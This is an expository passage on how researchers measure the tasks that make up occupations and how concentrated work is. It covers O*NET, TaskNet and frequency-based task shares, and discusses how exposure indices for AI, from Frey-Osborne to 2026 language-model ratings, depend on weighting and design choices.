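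In PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills, interviewers ask people in many countries how often they do things like read manuals, use spreadsheets or give presentations at work. Participants also take literacy and numeracy tests. Unlike O*NET, PIAAC therefore lets researchers compare individual bookkeepers, or see whether people with better numeracy do different work in the same occupation. But everyone is asked about the same general activities, so an answer about using spreadsheets doesn't distinguish closing the year's accounts from keeping a list of birthdays.

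Germany's employment surveys also ask individual workers about a short list of general activities. The surveys began in 1979, and recent rounds have each included about 20,000 people. Their main advantage is that they show how the work within an occupation has changed over several decades. Comparing two versions of O*NET is less reliable, since a task may appear in the newer version only because an analyst rewrote the list.

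Experts write ESCO, Europe's official classification of occupations, so it isn't a survey. They profile about 3,000 occupations and link each to skills and areas of knowledge from a list of almost 14,000, marking them as essential or optional for that occupation. ESCO separates occupations more finely than O*NET and uses the same skill entries across occupations and in more than two dozen languages. It doesn't record how often anyone uses a skill, so it can't show how workers divide their time.

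Job advertisements offer far larger samples. Meisenbacher and colleagues extracted tasks and other features from more than 155 million of them, which lets researchers follow changes by month, state and industry that O*NET's national averages can't show. But advertisements describe what employers think will attract or screen applicants, and they rarely mention the odd tasks that new employees discover after they start. Because Meisenbacher and colleagues looked for tasks that O*NET already lists, their data can show whether a listed task has become more or less common but are poorly suited to finding unlisted ones.

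### TaskNet: starting from interviews

*TaskNet* (Wang, Haupt and colleagues, 2026) started from workers' own descriptions of their work instead of a list written by analysts. Co-author Phil Lewis works at the National Center for O*NET Development, which maintains the official O*NET database.

*Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an interview system that collected accounts of everyday work from 132 people in six occupations, about 22 in each. Software put the 2,726 individual reports into a standard form and combined them by occupation into 202 statements. O*NET analysts accepted all 202, although that doesn't mean the statements have entered the official database. Another 318 workers then gave 7,923 ratings of the statements' relevance and importance.

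O*NET 31.0 has 118 statements for the same six occupations. Of the 202 TaskNet statements, 79 had no counterpart in O*NET and 58 revised an existing description. The other 65 presumably stayed close to what O*NET already had.

The researchers also checked both lists against work descriptions they hadn't used to build TaskNet. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* (2026) gives the results.

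| | O*NET | TaskNet |
|---|---|---|
| Number of statements for the six occupations | 118 | 202 |
| Share of tasks reported by other workers that the list covers | 79% | 89% |
| Share of activities in job advertisements that the list covers | 70.2% | 72.5% |

O*NET does fairly well on the first check, covering about four-fifths of the tasks that workers mentioned. TaskNet cuts the share missed from 21% to 11%, but needs 71% more statements. This is what one would expect if work has a long tail, with the first 20 statements for an occupation covering most of what people mention and each further statement adding less.

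These percentages count reports rather than hours. If an interviewee mentions answering email and preparing the annual budget, each presumably counts as one task, even if one takes 50 times as long as the other. The share of working time that O*NET covers could therefore be higher than 79% if the unlisted tasks are mostly small, or lower if people spend whole weeks on work that the list doesn't mention.

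The gap between the lists is much smaller for job advertisements, at 2.3 percentage points. One explanation is that TaskNet includes real work that employers don't advertise. Another is that the first check favoured TaskNet because it used the same kind of worker reports that TaskNet was built from. Workers who answer similar questions tend to describe their jobs at a similar level of detail. Checking the lists against direct observation, or diaries that workers kept during the day, would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

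All of these figures depend on what counts as a match, and neither EconoTimes nor Nordqvist explains how the researchers decided. If a bookkeeper reports "finding out why a customer paid less than the invoice", a lenient judge would match this to "Reconcile records of bank transactions", while a strict one would call it a missing task. Strict matching would find more missing tasks and lower the coverage of both lists. The ten-point gap between the lists should depend less on the matching rule, provided the researchers applied the same rule to both, but a strict rule would still favor a list with more detailed statements.

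Little of the missing work seems to result from AI. EconoTimes reports that Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to help train AI models, said AI adoption had created or reshaped five tasks. These included writing prompts and evaluating AI systems in software engineering, and reviewing AI-generated legal material. The five tasks make up less than 4% of the 137 statements the researchers added or revised. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from older changes in the occupations and from ordinary work that the official list never included.

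### What the interviews missed

TaskNet matched 75% of O*NET's 118 statements, so about 30 had no match in the interviews. Some of these may be obsolete. Others may be real tasks that nobody in a group of about 22 happened to do or remember, and rare tasks are the most likely to go unmentioned.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many tasks are on neither list. If TaskNet found 75% of the tasks outside O*NET, as it did of those inside it, then its 79 new tasks come from a total of about 105, and about 26 are missing from both lists. If some of the unmatched O*NET statements are obsolete, TaskNet's real success rate is higher and the estimate is too high. But tasks that O*NET's analysts overlooked are probably also harder than average to find in interviews, which would make the estimate too low.

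Combining the reports also removed detail. Each TaskNet statement combines more than 13 reports on average, so one statement about resolving payment problems could cover 13 quite different problems.

Six occupations are less than 1% of the 923 in O*NET. If the average occupation were also missing 13 statements, the database would be missing about 12,000 statements, but this is only a guide to the possible scale of the problem. Software engineering and legal work may change faster than most occupations, so their lists may go out of date sooner. A gap of 13 statements in a list of 20 also matters less where everyone in an occupation does much the same work than where employers divide up the work differently.

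Recruitment can affect which tasks a study finds. Mercor's *Software Developer* advertisement sought people to complete an online survey or interview of up to 30 minutes for an "O*NET Occupation Study". It required at least four years' experience and excluded software testers, web developers and programmers who work mainly from other people's designs. The advertisement doesn't mention TaskNet and may belong to a separate project. But any study with such rules would collect little information from beginners or from people whose jobs combine two occupations, and those combinations are part of the long tail.

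### How a fixed list cuts off the tail

Researchers often shorten O*NET's lists further before measuring anything about AI. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), a study of instructions that people have written for AI agents, uses importance ratings as weights, so it excludes 846 task statements that have no valid rating. The Equitable Growth survey of AI use shows workers only the ten most important tasks in their occupation, since nobody could answer questions about thousands of tasks. This leaves out 18 of a bookkeeper's 28 tasks.

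Many studies of chatbot conversations also have this problem, even though people can ask a chatbot about anything, because they assign each conversation to an O*NET task. A conversation about the cracked floor would probably be assigned to bank reconciliation, if it were assigned to any task. These studies can show that people use AI for unexpected tasks on the list, but they can't identify tasks that are missing from it.

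An unlisted task has a weight of zero in any such measure. Suppose the listed tasks take 80% of a bookkeeper's time, and AI can do 90% of that work acceptably. A study that uses the list will report 90%. If AI can do none of the unlisted work, the correct figure is 72% (0.8 × 0.9). If AI can do all of it, the correct figure is 92% (0.72 + 0.2). Testing AI on thousands more examples of the listed tasks would make the 90% more precise but would not narrow the range of 72% to 92%.

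Leaving out tasks can have a larger effect on estimated reliability across the whole job. Suppose the bookkeeper's job includes 13 unlisted tasks in addition to the 28 listed ones, and a system has an independent 95% chance of success at each task. It has a 24% chance of handling all 28 listed tasks, but only a 12% chance of handling all 41. Omitting the 13 tasks therefore doubles the estimated chance that the system could do the entire job, while the estimated average success rate stays at 95%.

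A longer list would help, but someone would still have to decide in advance what to put on it. Researchers could instead sample working time directly, for example by contacting bookkeepers at random moments and asking what they are doing. Rare tasks would then turn up in proportion to the time they take, whether or not anyone had thought to list them.

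## Estimates of how concentrated work is

For over two decades, the US government has surveyed how Americans spend their days. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating time spent on work tasks* that the survey's categories are too broad to separate one work task from another, so researchers estimate how concentrated work is from O*NET survey answers about how often workers do each task. Converting an answer such as "more than monthly" into a share of someone's work requires several assumptions, some of which affect rare tasks much more than common ones.

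### From frequency answers to task shares

Bouquet and Sheffi first convert each answer into a number of occasions a year, based on 260 eight-hour working days. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of how well generative AI suits different occupations, uses the same numbers.

| Survey answer | Treated as | Occasions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly or less | once a year | 1 |
| More than yearly | once a quarter | 4 |
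| More than monthly | twice a month | 24 |
| More than weekly | twice a week | 104 |
| Daily | once every working day | 260 |
| Several times daily | three times every working day | 780 |
| Hourly or more | eight times every working day | 2,080 |

Let R be the share of an occupation's workers who do a task, and F_r the share of those workers who give answer r, which stands for w_r occasions a year. The average number of occasions per worker is

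μ = R × (F₁w₁ + F₂w₂ + … + F₇w₇).

Suppose 80% of workers in an occupation do a task. Of those, half do it daily, a quarter do it several times a day, and a quarter do it more than once a week. They do it an average of 351 times a year (0.5 × 260 + 0.25 × 780 + 0.25 × 104). Multiplying by 0.8 gives 281 times a year per worker, averaged over everyone in the occupation.

A task's share is its μ divided by the sum of μ over all the occupation's tasks. Bouquet and Sheffi illustrate this with farm labour contractors, who recruit and supervise agricultural workers and have only seven tasks.

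| Task | Occasions a year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supervise contracted employees | 471 | 24.1% |
| Employ foremen to deal with workers | 354 | 18.1% |
| Pay wages | 343 | 17.5% |
| Provide food, water and sanitation | 287 | 14.6% |
| Recruit and hire workers | 246 | 12.6% |
| Furnish tools | 142 | 7.3% |
| Direct and transport workers to sites | 116 | 5.9% |

The occasions total about 1,960, and 471 is 24% of that. The figures for single tasks are imprecise because few people answer the survey. For paying wages, the standard error is 7.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 32%.

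Averaging the counts also lets a few people who do a task constantly outweigh many who hardly do it. If one respondent in ten answers "hourly or more" and the other nine answer "yearly or less", the task averages 209 occasions a year, twice the figure for a task that everyone does "more than weekly". Researchers can instead select frequent tasks, but as *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* explains, they must then decide which answers count as frequent and how many workers have to give them.

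### What the shares look like

Bouquet and Sheffi calculated shares for 290 occupations in the US Census classification. The median occupation has 19 tasks. On average, the largest task takes 12% of an occupation's labour, the three largest take 31% and the five largest 46%. If 19 tasks had equal shares, any three would take 16%, about half of the 31% that the three largest take. In a larger set of 329 occupations, the median share of the ten largest tasks was 79%, leaving about a fifth of the labour for the rest.

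They also report a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists more often apply to incomes. Their version runs from 0, when all tasks have equal shares of the labour, to 1, when a single task accounts for all of it. The mean is 0.355. An occupation with 20 tasks would have about that value if five of them accounted for 59% of the labour in equal parts and the other 15 split the rest equally.

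The Gini coefficient and the top-three share can give conflicting measures of how concentrated a job is. Farm labour contractors have a Gini coefficient of about 0.27, which is below average, but their top three tasks take up 60% of their labour. Their tasks are fairly equal in size, but there are only seven of them. A high top-three share can therefore mean that a job is concentrated or that its task list is short.

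For the whole economy, Bouquet and Sheffi multiplied each task's share by the amount of labour in its occupation and ranked all 8,491 tasks. The last column below shows each group's labour divided by its number of tasks.

| Tasks, ranked by labour | Number of tasks | Share of labour | Full-time workers per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 85 | 18.3% | 180,000 |
| Next 4% | 340 | 26.6% | 65,000 |
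| Next 5% | 425 | 16.1% | 32,000 |
| Other 90% | 7,641 | 39.0% | 4,300 |

An average task in the bottom group takes about 0.005% of the labour, so adding one to a test of AI would barely change how much work the test covers. But the whole group takes the equivalent of nearly 33 million full-time workers. When Bouquet and Sheffi ranked tasks by the wages employers pay for them, the top tenth's share was 66% instead of 61%.

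These percentages cover only the 290 occupations, which make up 65.3% of US labour. The other occupations either lack usable frequency answers from workers in O*NET or had no match in the Census classification. The largest tenth of tasks accounts for 61% of the labour in the 290 occupations, or about 40% of all US labour. Nobody has measured how concentrated work is in the excluded occupations.

### Frequent tasks and long tasks

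O*NET doesn't record how long tasks take, so the 31% is the three most frequent tasks' share of all the occasions on which workers do a task. It equals their share of working time only if every task takes the same amount of time.

Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that this could undercount rare, lengthy work, and they tested how much it matters. In one check, they assumed that nonroutine tasks take longer than routine ones. The original shares explained 86% of the variation in the new shares when nonroutine tasks took twice as long, and 56% when they took five times as long. But nonroutine tasks aren't necessarily rare, and much of the year-end close is routine, so this check would still undercount it.

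In another check, Bouquet and Sheffi compressed the frequency scale so that "hourly or more" counted 100 times as much as "yearly or less" instead of 2,080 times. A daily task then counted 25 times as much as a yearly one instead of 260 times, which has the same effect as assuming that the yearly task takes about ten times as long as the daily one each time it is done. The original shares explained 97% of the variation in the new ones. Bouquet and Sheffi consider it unlikely that durations differ by more than a factor of ten, but a 40-hour close lasts 480 times as long as a five-minute job. Their checks also compare whole sets of shares and don't give a new top-three figure, which could change even if most shares stayed similar.

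Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to estimate the missing durations for 876 occupations. They had a language model, GPT-5.2, compare pairs of tasks and choose the one that takes longer on a single occasion. They used these choices to rank each occupation's tasks by duration, then searched for durations that fitted the ranking and, when multiplied by O*NET's frequencies, added up to a seven-hour day. They left the eighth hour for breaks, commuting and unlisted tasks.

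Their estimates suggest that how often a task is done is a poor guide to how much time it takes. Task rankings by frequency and by estimated time had a statistically significant correlation in only 131 of the 876 occupations. The average correlation in those 131 was −0.32, so more frequent tasks tended to take less of the day. Ranking only core tasks, by frequency multiplied by O*NET's importance rating, worked better. That ranking correlated significantly with estimated time in 575 occupations, with an average correlation of 0.61.

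To check the language model's judgement, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations, including lawyers and secretaries, to compare tasks in the same way. The model's ranking agreed with the workers' combined ranking about as well as a typical individual worker's did. This supports the order of the durations but not their size, since you can know that a year-end close takes longer than a bank reconciliation without knowing how many hours either takes. Where several sets of durations fitted the ranking, the researchers chose the one with the widest gap between the longest and shortest task, which may give long tasks too much time. The most different alternatives they found differed from the chosen durations by an average of about 1.5 hours in a seven-hour day. In 64% of occupations, no set of durations fitted the whole ranking, so they had to drop part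 of it.

These results cast more doubt on which tasks are the largest than on whether a few tasks dominate. Accounting for how long tasks take can make work look more or less concentrated. If every task took equally long each time it was done, farm labour contractors would spend 60% of their time on their top three tasks. That share would fall to 54% if transporting workers took three times as long as any other task, and rise to 73% if supervision did instead.

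Some rare tasks take up a negligible share of work time however long they last. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues calculate from O*NET survey answers that dental hygienists run community health clinics 0.001 times a day on average. Even if each clinic took a whole working day, clinics would fill only a thousandth of the average hygienist's working time. Rare tasks add up to a large share of work time only if they are both long and numerous.

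How tasks are weighted can change a forecast considerably. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that language models could speed up 44% of a massage therapist's tasks when core tasks count double, but that these tasks, such as keeping treatment records, fill only 16% of the working day. For actuaries, they estimate 37% of tasks but 89% of the working day, because the tasks that models could speed up include long pieces of analysis.

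Bouquet and Sheffi use wages as further evidence for their shares. After accounting for education, industry and how routine the work is, they found that hourly pay was about 6% higher in occupations that were one standard deviation more concentrated. When they replaced their shares with O*NET's importance ratings, the relationship turned negative. Frequency therefore provides information about jobs that importance ratings don't, but a link with pay can't establish that frequency measures hours.

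### Missing tasks and finer lists

The estimates count unlisted tasks as zero, so the listed tasks make up all of an occupation's labour. If unlisted work takes 20% of an occupation's time, the top three tasks' share of the job falls from 31% to 25%, and the top five's from 46% to 37%. The interviews for TaskNet found many unlisted tasks but didn't measure how long they take, so the size of this correction is unknown.

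Bouquet and Sheffi also had to drop listed tasks with missing or unreliable answers, which cut O*NET's ratings file from 17,639 tasks in 879 occupations to 11,775 tasks in 661. Most of the loss came from dropping whole occupations, but the average occupation's list also shrank from about 20 tasks to 18. Tasks that few people do are more likely to have too few answers, so this probably removed more of the tail than of the core.

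Measured concentration also depends on how finely a list divides the work. In an average occupation, the largest task takes 12.1% of the labour and the next largest 10.2%. If analysts split every task into two equal halves, the new top three would be both halves of the largest task and one half of the second. Together they would take 17% of the labour, compared with 31% for the original top three, although the work would be the same. The Gini coefficient would hardly change. The share of the largest tenth of tasks would also hardly change, because that tenth would contain twice as many tasks. Those two measures are therefore better for comparing lists of different lengths, provided analysts divide large and small tasks equally finely. If they describe the main part of a job in more detail than the rest, all of these measures understate how concentrated the work is.

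Job advertisements give an idea of how long a list of an occupation's tasks could become. O*NET lists 13 tasks for economists, while *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) reports 24,048 unique tasks in 2,818 economist vacancies, or more than eight per vacancy. In a list that long, almost every task is rare. Some of the variety must come from employers describing the same work in different words, and some from real differences between tasks such as analysing trade policy and forecasting tax revenue, but a count of unique descriptions can't show how much comes from each.

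Merging occupations can make work look scattered even if each person does only a few things, because it combines the work of people who do different jobs. Splitting tasks has the opposite effect. One Census category in Bouquet and Sheffi's larger set of occupations contains 589 tasks, and probably no one does all of them.

### Differences between workers in the same occupation

The same problem can arise within a well-defined occupation. If half of all bookkeepers spent the whole day on invoices and the other half spent it on payroll, each task would have an average share of 50%, even though each bookkeeper did only one of them. An individual's work can therefore be more concentrated than the occupation's average suggests, and the size of the gap depends on how much the work of people with the same job title differs.

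*Putting Tasks to the Test* (Autor and Handel, 2013) used a survey of 1,333 US workers in 241 occupations to score each worker on three scales. The abstract scale combined using advanced mathematics, reading long documents, solving problems that take at least half an hour, and time spent managing others. The routine scale covered short, repetitive tasks and a lack of face-to-face contact with people such as customers. The manual scale was the proportion of the day spent on physical work.

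Occupation accounted for 53% of the variation between workers in abstract tasks, 48% in routine tasks and 62% in manual tasks. These figures are somewhat too high because, with only five or six people per occupation, some of the differences between occupations arise by chance. A standard correction lowers them to roughly 43%, 36% and 54%. Occupation therefore explains much of the variation in people's work but leaves about half of it unexplained.

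Part of that remainder is error, since two people with identical jobs may answer a survey differently. But Autor and Handel found that the differences also predicted pay. Within an occupation, people who scored one standard deviation higher on abstract tasks earned about 7% more per hour, and those who scored one standard deviation higher on manual tasks earned about 14% less. Random survey errors wouldn't produce this pattern, although it could partly reflect differences between the workers.

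Later research uses larger or more detailed sources. *Task Variation Within Occupations* (2017) used the German surveys of individual workers, because studies that give everyone in an occupation the same task profile cannot show how their tasks differ. Martin-Caughey (2021), in *What's in an Occupation?*, used Americans' own descriptions of their job titles and tasks, and argued that the usual occupational categories conceal potentially important patterns.

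General scales like Autor and Handel's can't show how many specific tasks two workers have in common. Two workers who do the same tasks in different proportions could even have different scores.

### Unusual combinations of common tasks

Whether a standard test could represent a job depends on what is unique about the job. Differences between workers are sometimes taken as evidence that every job is unique, and therefore that no such test could work. Suppose an occupation has 20 tasks, that 90% of workers do each of the first ten and 50% do each of the other ten, and that doing one task has no bearing on whether a worker does another.

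Two workers match on one of the common tasks if both do it or neither does, which has a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. For each of the other ten, the probability is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The chance that they match on all 20 is

0.82¹⁰ × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.000134,

or about one in 7,500. Almost every pair of workers therefore has different task bundles. But the average worker does 14 tasks (10 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.5), and two workers have an average of 10.6 in common (10 × 0.9² + 10 × 0.5²). They share about three-quarters of their tasks.

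A longer list makes identical bundles much rarer without changing the overlap much. The last column of the table applies the same percentages to a list like the bookkeepers', with 13 common tasks and 15 less common ones.

| | 20 tasks | 28 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks done by 90% of workers | 10 | 13 |
| Tasks done by 50% of workers | 10 | 15 |
| Chance that two workers have identical bundles | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 430,000 |
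| Average number of tasks per worker | 14 | 19.2 |
| Average number that two workers share | 10.6 (76%) | 14.3 (74%) |

Real tasks tend to come in clusters. A bookkeeper who runs payroll probably also files payroll taxes, which makes identical bundles more common than in the example. Clustering doesn't change the average number of tasks that two randomly chosen workers share, because that depends only on how many people do each task. If the common tasks also take longer, the overlap is larger when measured in working time. When each common task takes twice as long as each of the others, the overlap in the 20-task example rises from 76% of tasks to 81% of working time.

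Unique combinations of tasks are therefore weak evidence that work is mostly idiosyncratic. Workers in an occupation can have thousands of different combinations of the same 20 tasks, and a test of all 20 would include every task that any of them does. It would still miss difficulties that arise only when tasks interact, such as a change of accounting software in the middle of the year-end close. It would also miss unusual instances of ordinary tasks, such as a payment with a deduction for a cracked floor.

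The variety matters much more to an employer who wants to replace one particular person. Suppose an AI system does 18 of the 20 tasks perfectly and fails at two of the less common ones. The average worker does one of those two, so the system can handle 13 of that worker's 14 tasks, or 93%. But it can do the whole job only for workers who do neither task, who are a quarter of the workforce (0.5 × 0.5). If the system instead fails at two of the common tasks, it still does 90% of the list, but the average worker does 1.8 of the tasks it can't do, and it can do the whole job for only 1% of workers.

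### Whether larger tasks are easier to automate

If AI were better at tasks that take up more of a job, the concentration of work would be a quick way to forecast automation. AI might be better at these tasks because people leave more examples of what they do often, which gives it more to learn from.

Brandes and Wattenhofer (2016) looked for such a pattern in *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box*, a reanalysis of Frey and Osborne's widely quoted estimate that 47% of US employment was at risk of automation. They first converted O*NET's answers about how often workers do each task into each task's share of a job. They let the conversion differ between jobs, rather than fixing a number of occasions for each answer, but kept it similar for related jobs and never gave a more frequent answer less weight. They found almost no correlation between a task's share and its probability of automation.

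The finding is weaker than it sounds because nobody had judged or tested the individual tasks. Frey and Osborne's work gave each job a single probability of automation. Brandes and Wattenhofer used these to infer probabilities for tasks, looking for values whose weighted average matched the job's probability and that were similar for similar tasks. Nearly all tasks got a probability of 0 or 1, and some results were odd. For judges, writing decisions on cases got a 1, while researching legal issues and writing opinions on them got a 0.

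Brandes and Wattenhofer also tested the method by leaving out one job at a time and predicting its probability from related tasks in other jobs. For more than half of the jobs, the prediction was within 20 percentage points of the original. For compensation and benefits managers, the prediction was 9% and the original was 96%. They thought their own figure was more plausible, but if either set of numbers has errors this large, a real relationship between share and automation could easily go undetected.

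A task's share of one job is also a poor measure of how many examples of it exist. The building firm's bookkeeper closes the year's accounts only once a year, but bookkeepers at many other firms do too, and accountants have written down the rules. She may talk to the foreman about payments every day, but nobody outside the firm has a record of those conversations.

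## Ratings of which tasks AI could speed up

A task's share of a job shows how much labour would be affected if AI took it over, but someone still has to judge whether AI could do it. Researchers have asked experts, hired raters and language models to judge this for whole occupations, for the abilities that work requires and for single tasks. They then combine the answers into a score for each occupation, usually called an exposure index. How they combine the answers can change the number of workers counted as exposed by tens of millions.

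### Indices from before ChatGPT

Frey and Osborne, who published the 47% estimate in 2013, rated whole occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged whether machines could take over each of 70 occupations. They then fitted a statistical model relating those judgments to O*NET's ratings of requirements such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. Occupations with a probability above 70% employed 47% of US workers.

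Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn replied that people in the same occupation do different work. They used workers' answers to the PIAAC skills survey to estimate how Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities varied with the tasks people reported. This gave them a probability for each worker instead of each occupation, and only 9% of US workers had a probability above 70%. Many people in occupations that Frey and Osborne rated high-risk reported working in groups or dealing with customers face to face, which lowered their estimated probability.

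Much of the gap comes from counting workers whose probability of automation is above 70%. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers and an average probability of 75%. If every worker is assigned the average, all 100 are at high risk. If 40 have a probability of 90% and 60 have 65%, the average is still 75%, but only 40 are at high risk. Arntz and colleagues' statistical method may also have pulled extreme probabilities towards the middle, which would leave fewer people above 70%. They did not reassess what machines could do, so any errors in Frey and Osborne's original judgements carry over into the 9% figure.

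In 2018, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock shifted the focus from whole occupations to individual work activities. According to Putka and colleagues' review for O*NET, human raters scored 2,069 detailed work activities from 1 to 5 on 23 criteria about whether a machine-learning system could learn to do the activity from examples. Each occupation's score was the average for its activities, weighted by importance.

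Michael Webb based his 2019 index on patents instead of raters. He extracted verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose disease", from the titles of AI patents and looked for similar pairs in O*NET's task statements. The more often a task's pairs appeared in patents, the higher its score. But a patent shows only that someone worked on a problem, and the method can miss a task when an inventor described it in different words.

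Felten, Raj and Seamans asked crowd workers which of 52 human abilities in O*NET were related to each of 10 AI applications, such as speech recognition and language modelling. An occupation's score depended on how much it used each ability. One advantage of rating abilities instead of tasks is that a bookkeeper relies on many of the same abilities for unlisted work as for listed work. But the scores don't show which tasks AI would speed up, and Felten and colleagues took no position on whether AI would replace workers or help them.

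### The halved-time test

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) built the index that most later research starts from. They asked whether access to a large language model would at least halve the time a person needs for a task, at equal quality. Quality counted as equal if the person receiving the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped. They acknowledged that the threshold of half was somewhat arbitrary, and chose it partly because raters would find it easy to interpret.

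Raters had to imagine a worker of average skill with a laptop and OpenAI's most powerful model. The model could take in about 2,000 words of text and knew nothing about the past year unless the worker supplied it. Raters then gave each task one of these labels:

- **E0:** the model wouldn't halve the time, or would lower the quality.
- **E1:** a chatbot alone would halve the time, as with translating or summarising a text of moderate length.
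- **E2:** a chatbot alone wouldn't, but software built on the model could, for example by searching a company's own records.
- **E3:** the time saving would require a system that can read or create images. Eloundou and colleagues counted these tasks as E2 in their results.

To turn the labels into an occupation's score, let s_i be the weight given to task i, with the weights adding up to one. Let c_i be 1 if the task is E1, δ if it is E2 or E3, and 0 if it is E0. The score is

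exposure = s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + … + s_n c_n.

The number δ is the credit for software that someone would still have to build or connect. Eloundou and colleagues calculated a low score (alpha) with δ = 0, a middle score (beta) with δ = ½ and a high score (zeta) with δ = 1. They used half credit in the middle score because deploying such software takes further investment. For many of their results, they also gave core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones.

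The choice of weights can matter as much as the labels. Suppose the building firm's bookkeeper has only five tasks. The labels below are illustrative and follow the 2023 definitions.

| Task | Label | Reason | O*NET status (assumed, except for payroll) | Share of her time (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write reminders to late payers | E1 | A chatbot can draft them | Core | 5% |
| Enter figures from paper invoices | E3 | Needs a system that reads images | Core | 40% |
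| Reconcile bank transactions | E2 | Needs software connected to the firm's accounts | Core | 30% |
| Run payroll | E2 | Needs software connected to staff records | Supplemental | 15% |
| Take cheques to the bank | E0 | Physical | Supplemental | 10% |

Her exposure then depends on how the tasks are weighted and how much credit E2 and E3 receive.

| Weighting | No credit (alpha) | Half credit (beta) | Full credit (zeta) |
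|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks equal | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Core tasks count double | 25% | 56% | 88% |
| By working time | 5% | 48% | 90% |

The same five labels can give the bookkeeper an exposure score anywhere from 5% to 90%. The half-credit score is also easy to misread, because with equal weights it is 50% even though a chatbot alone would speed up only one of her five tasks.

Eloundou and colleagues used 19,265 O*NET tasks and 2,087 detailed work activities. They labelled the clearly physical activities themselves and left the rest to annotators who had reviewed the output of earlier GPT models for OpenAI. These annotators knew the models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, and they usually didn't know which jobs an activity belonged to. GPT-4 separately labelled all the tasks. The researchers had adjusted its instructions to bring its labels closer to a sample of the human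 ones, so the two sets of ratings aren't fully independent.

The human raters and GPT-4 agreed on whether a chatbot alone would halve the time for 81% of tasks. They would have agreed on about 75% by chance, because the humans said yes for only 15% of tasks and GPT-4 for 14%. The figures imply that both said yes for only about 5% of tasks, so GPT-4 said yes to about a third of the tasks that the humans did. Agreement was much further above chance on the broader question of whether a chatbot or software built on it could halve the time. They agreed on 82% of tasks, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

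A small change in GPT-4's instructions also lowered the average score it gave occupations, at half credit, from 0.33 to 0.26. An index built from one model's answers to one prompt is therefore less precise than it looks.

The estimates depend heavily on whether additional software is included. A chatbot alone could halve the time for about 15% of tasks. Adding software that people could build raised this to 47% according to the human raters and 56% according to GPT-4. (This 47% is a share of tasks and is unrelated to Frey and Osborne's figure, which is a share of employment.) When tasks that need additional software got half credit, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. In the human ratings, 3% of workers had about half or more of their tasks exposed to a chatbot alone, compared with 49%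 when all the additional software was included.

These scores differ from the earlier ones. After accounting for pay and the other indices, Eloundou and colleagues found that occupations with a higher Frey-Osborne probability had, if anything, slightly lower exposure to language models. Felten's scores were mostly unrelated to the new ones. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock's suitability scores rose with exposure but varied little between occupations, with averages from 2.60 to 3.55 on the five-point scale. Most jobs seem to combine activities that suit machine learning with others that don't.

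### Seven models and 18,796 task ratings

Economists were still using the 2023 labels in 2026, after the models those labels described had become obsolete. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) rebuilt the index with newer models and tested how much its design affects the results. They kept the halved-time test but changed the hypothetical technology to an AI agent that can browse the web, edit documents and spreadsheets, and use ordinary office software through the worker's account. A task counts as E2 only if it needs more than that, such as a custom connection to a company's internal database.

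Seven downloadable language models from six developers each rated all 18,796 occupation-task pairs in O*NET. The researchers varied two parts of the design, one of which was context. With context, a model received up to five relevant passages from news articles and research abstracts, along with O*NET data on working conditions. It also had to divide the task into two to five steps and choose a label based on the steps that take most of the time. Without context, it received only the descriptions of the task and occupation.

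The other part was calibration. The uncalibrated version counted all seven models equally, while for the calibrated version Mouchel and colleagues weighted the models so that their combined ratings matched records of Claude use as closely as possible. Only 7.6% of the matched tasks had any recorded use, so the weighting favoured models that gave low ratings. The model with the lowest average received 51% of the weight, and two others received none.

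For each version, the researchers calculated exposure scores that gave half credit to tasks rated E2 or E3, then counted the US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5. Using the 2023 index, they counted 36.2 million.

| | Uncalibrated | Calibrated to Claude use |
|---|---|---|
| Without context | 69.0 million | 49.9 million |
| With context | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |

The rating models and the definition of exposure were the same in all four versions, but the highest count of exposed workers is more than twice the lowest. Three of the counts are higher than the 2023 index's and one is lower. The context given to the models had a large effect, but the experiment can't show whether the articles, the data on working conditions or the instruction to divide up the task caused it, because the models received all three together.

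Mouchel and colleagues then varied the credit for E2 and E3 in the two versions with context. The figures are again millions of workers in occupations scoring above 0.5.

| Credit for E2 and E3 (δ) | 2023 index | With context, uncalibrated | With context, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
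| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Both new versions count more exposed workers than the 2023 index when additional software gets no credit, but far fewer when it gets full credit. This is because GPT-4 had put 41.4% of tasks in E2 or E3, which depend on software that someone might build, while each of the seven newer models put only 12% to 24% there when given context. Six of the seven also rated more tasks as E1, meaning that AI could speed them up today, than GPT-4's 13.5%.

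Counting workers above the 0.5 threshold exaggerates the effect of the credit δ. When δ rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the 2023 index's average score across workers rises from 0.25 to 0.35, but the number of workers above the threshold more than triples, because many occupations score just below it and cross it together. Frey and Osborne's count has a similar weakness. In both cases, an average score would be a steadier measure than a headcount.

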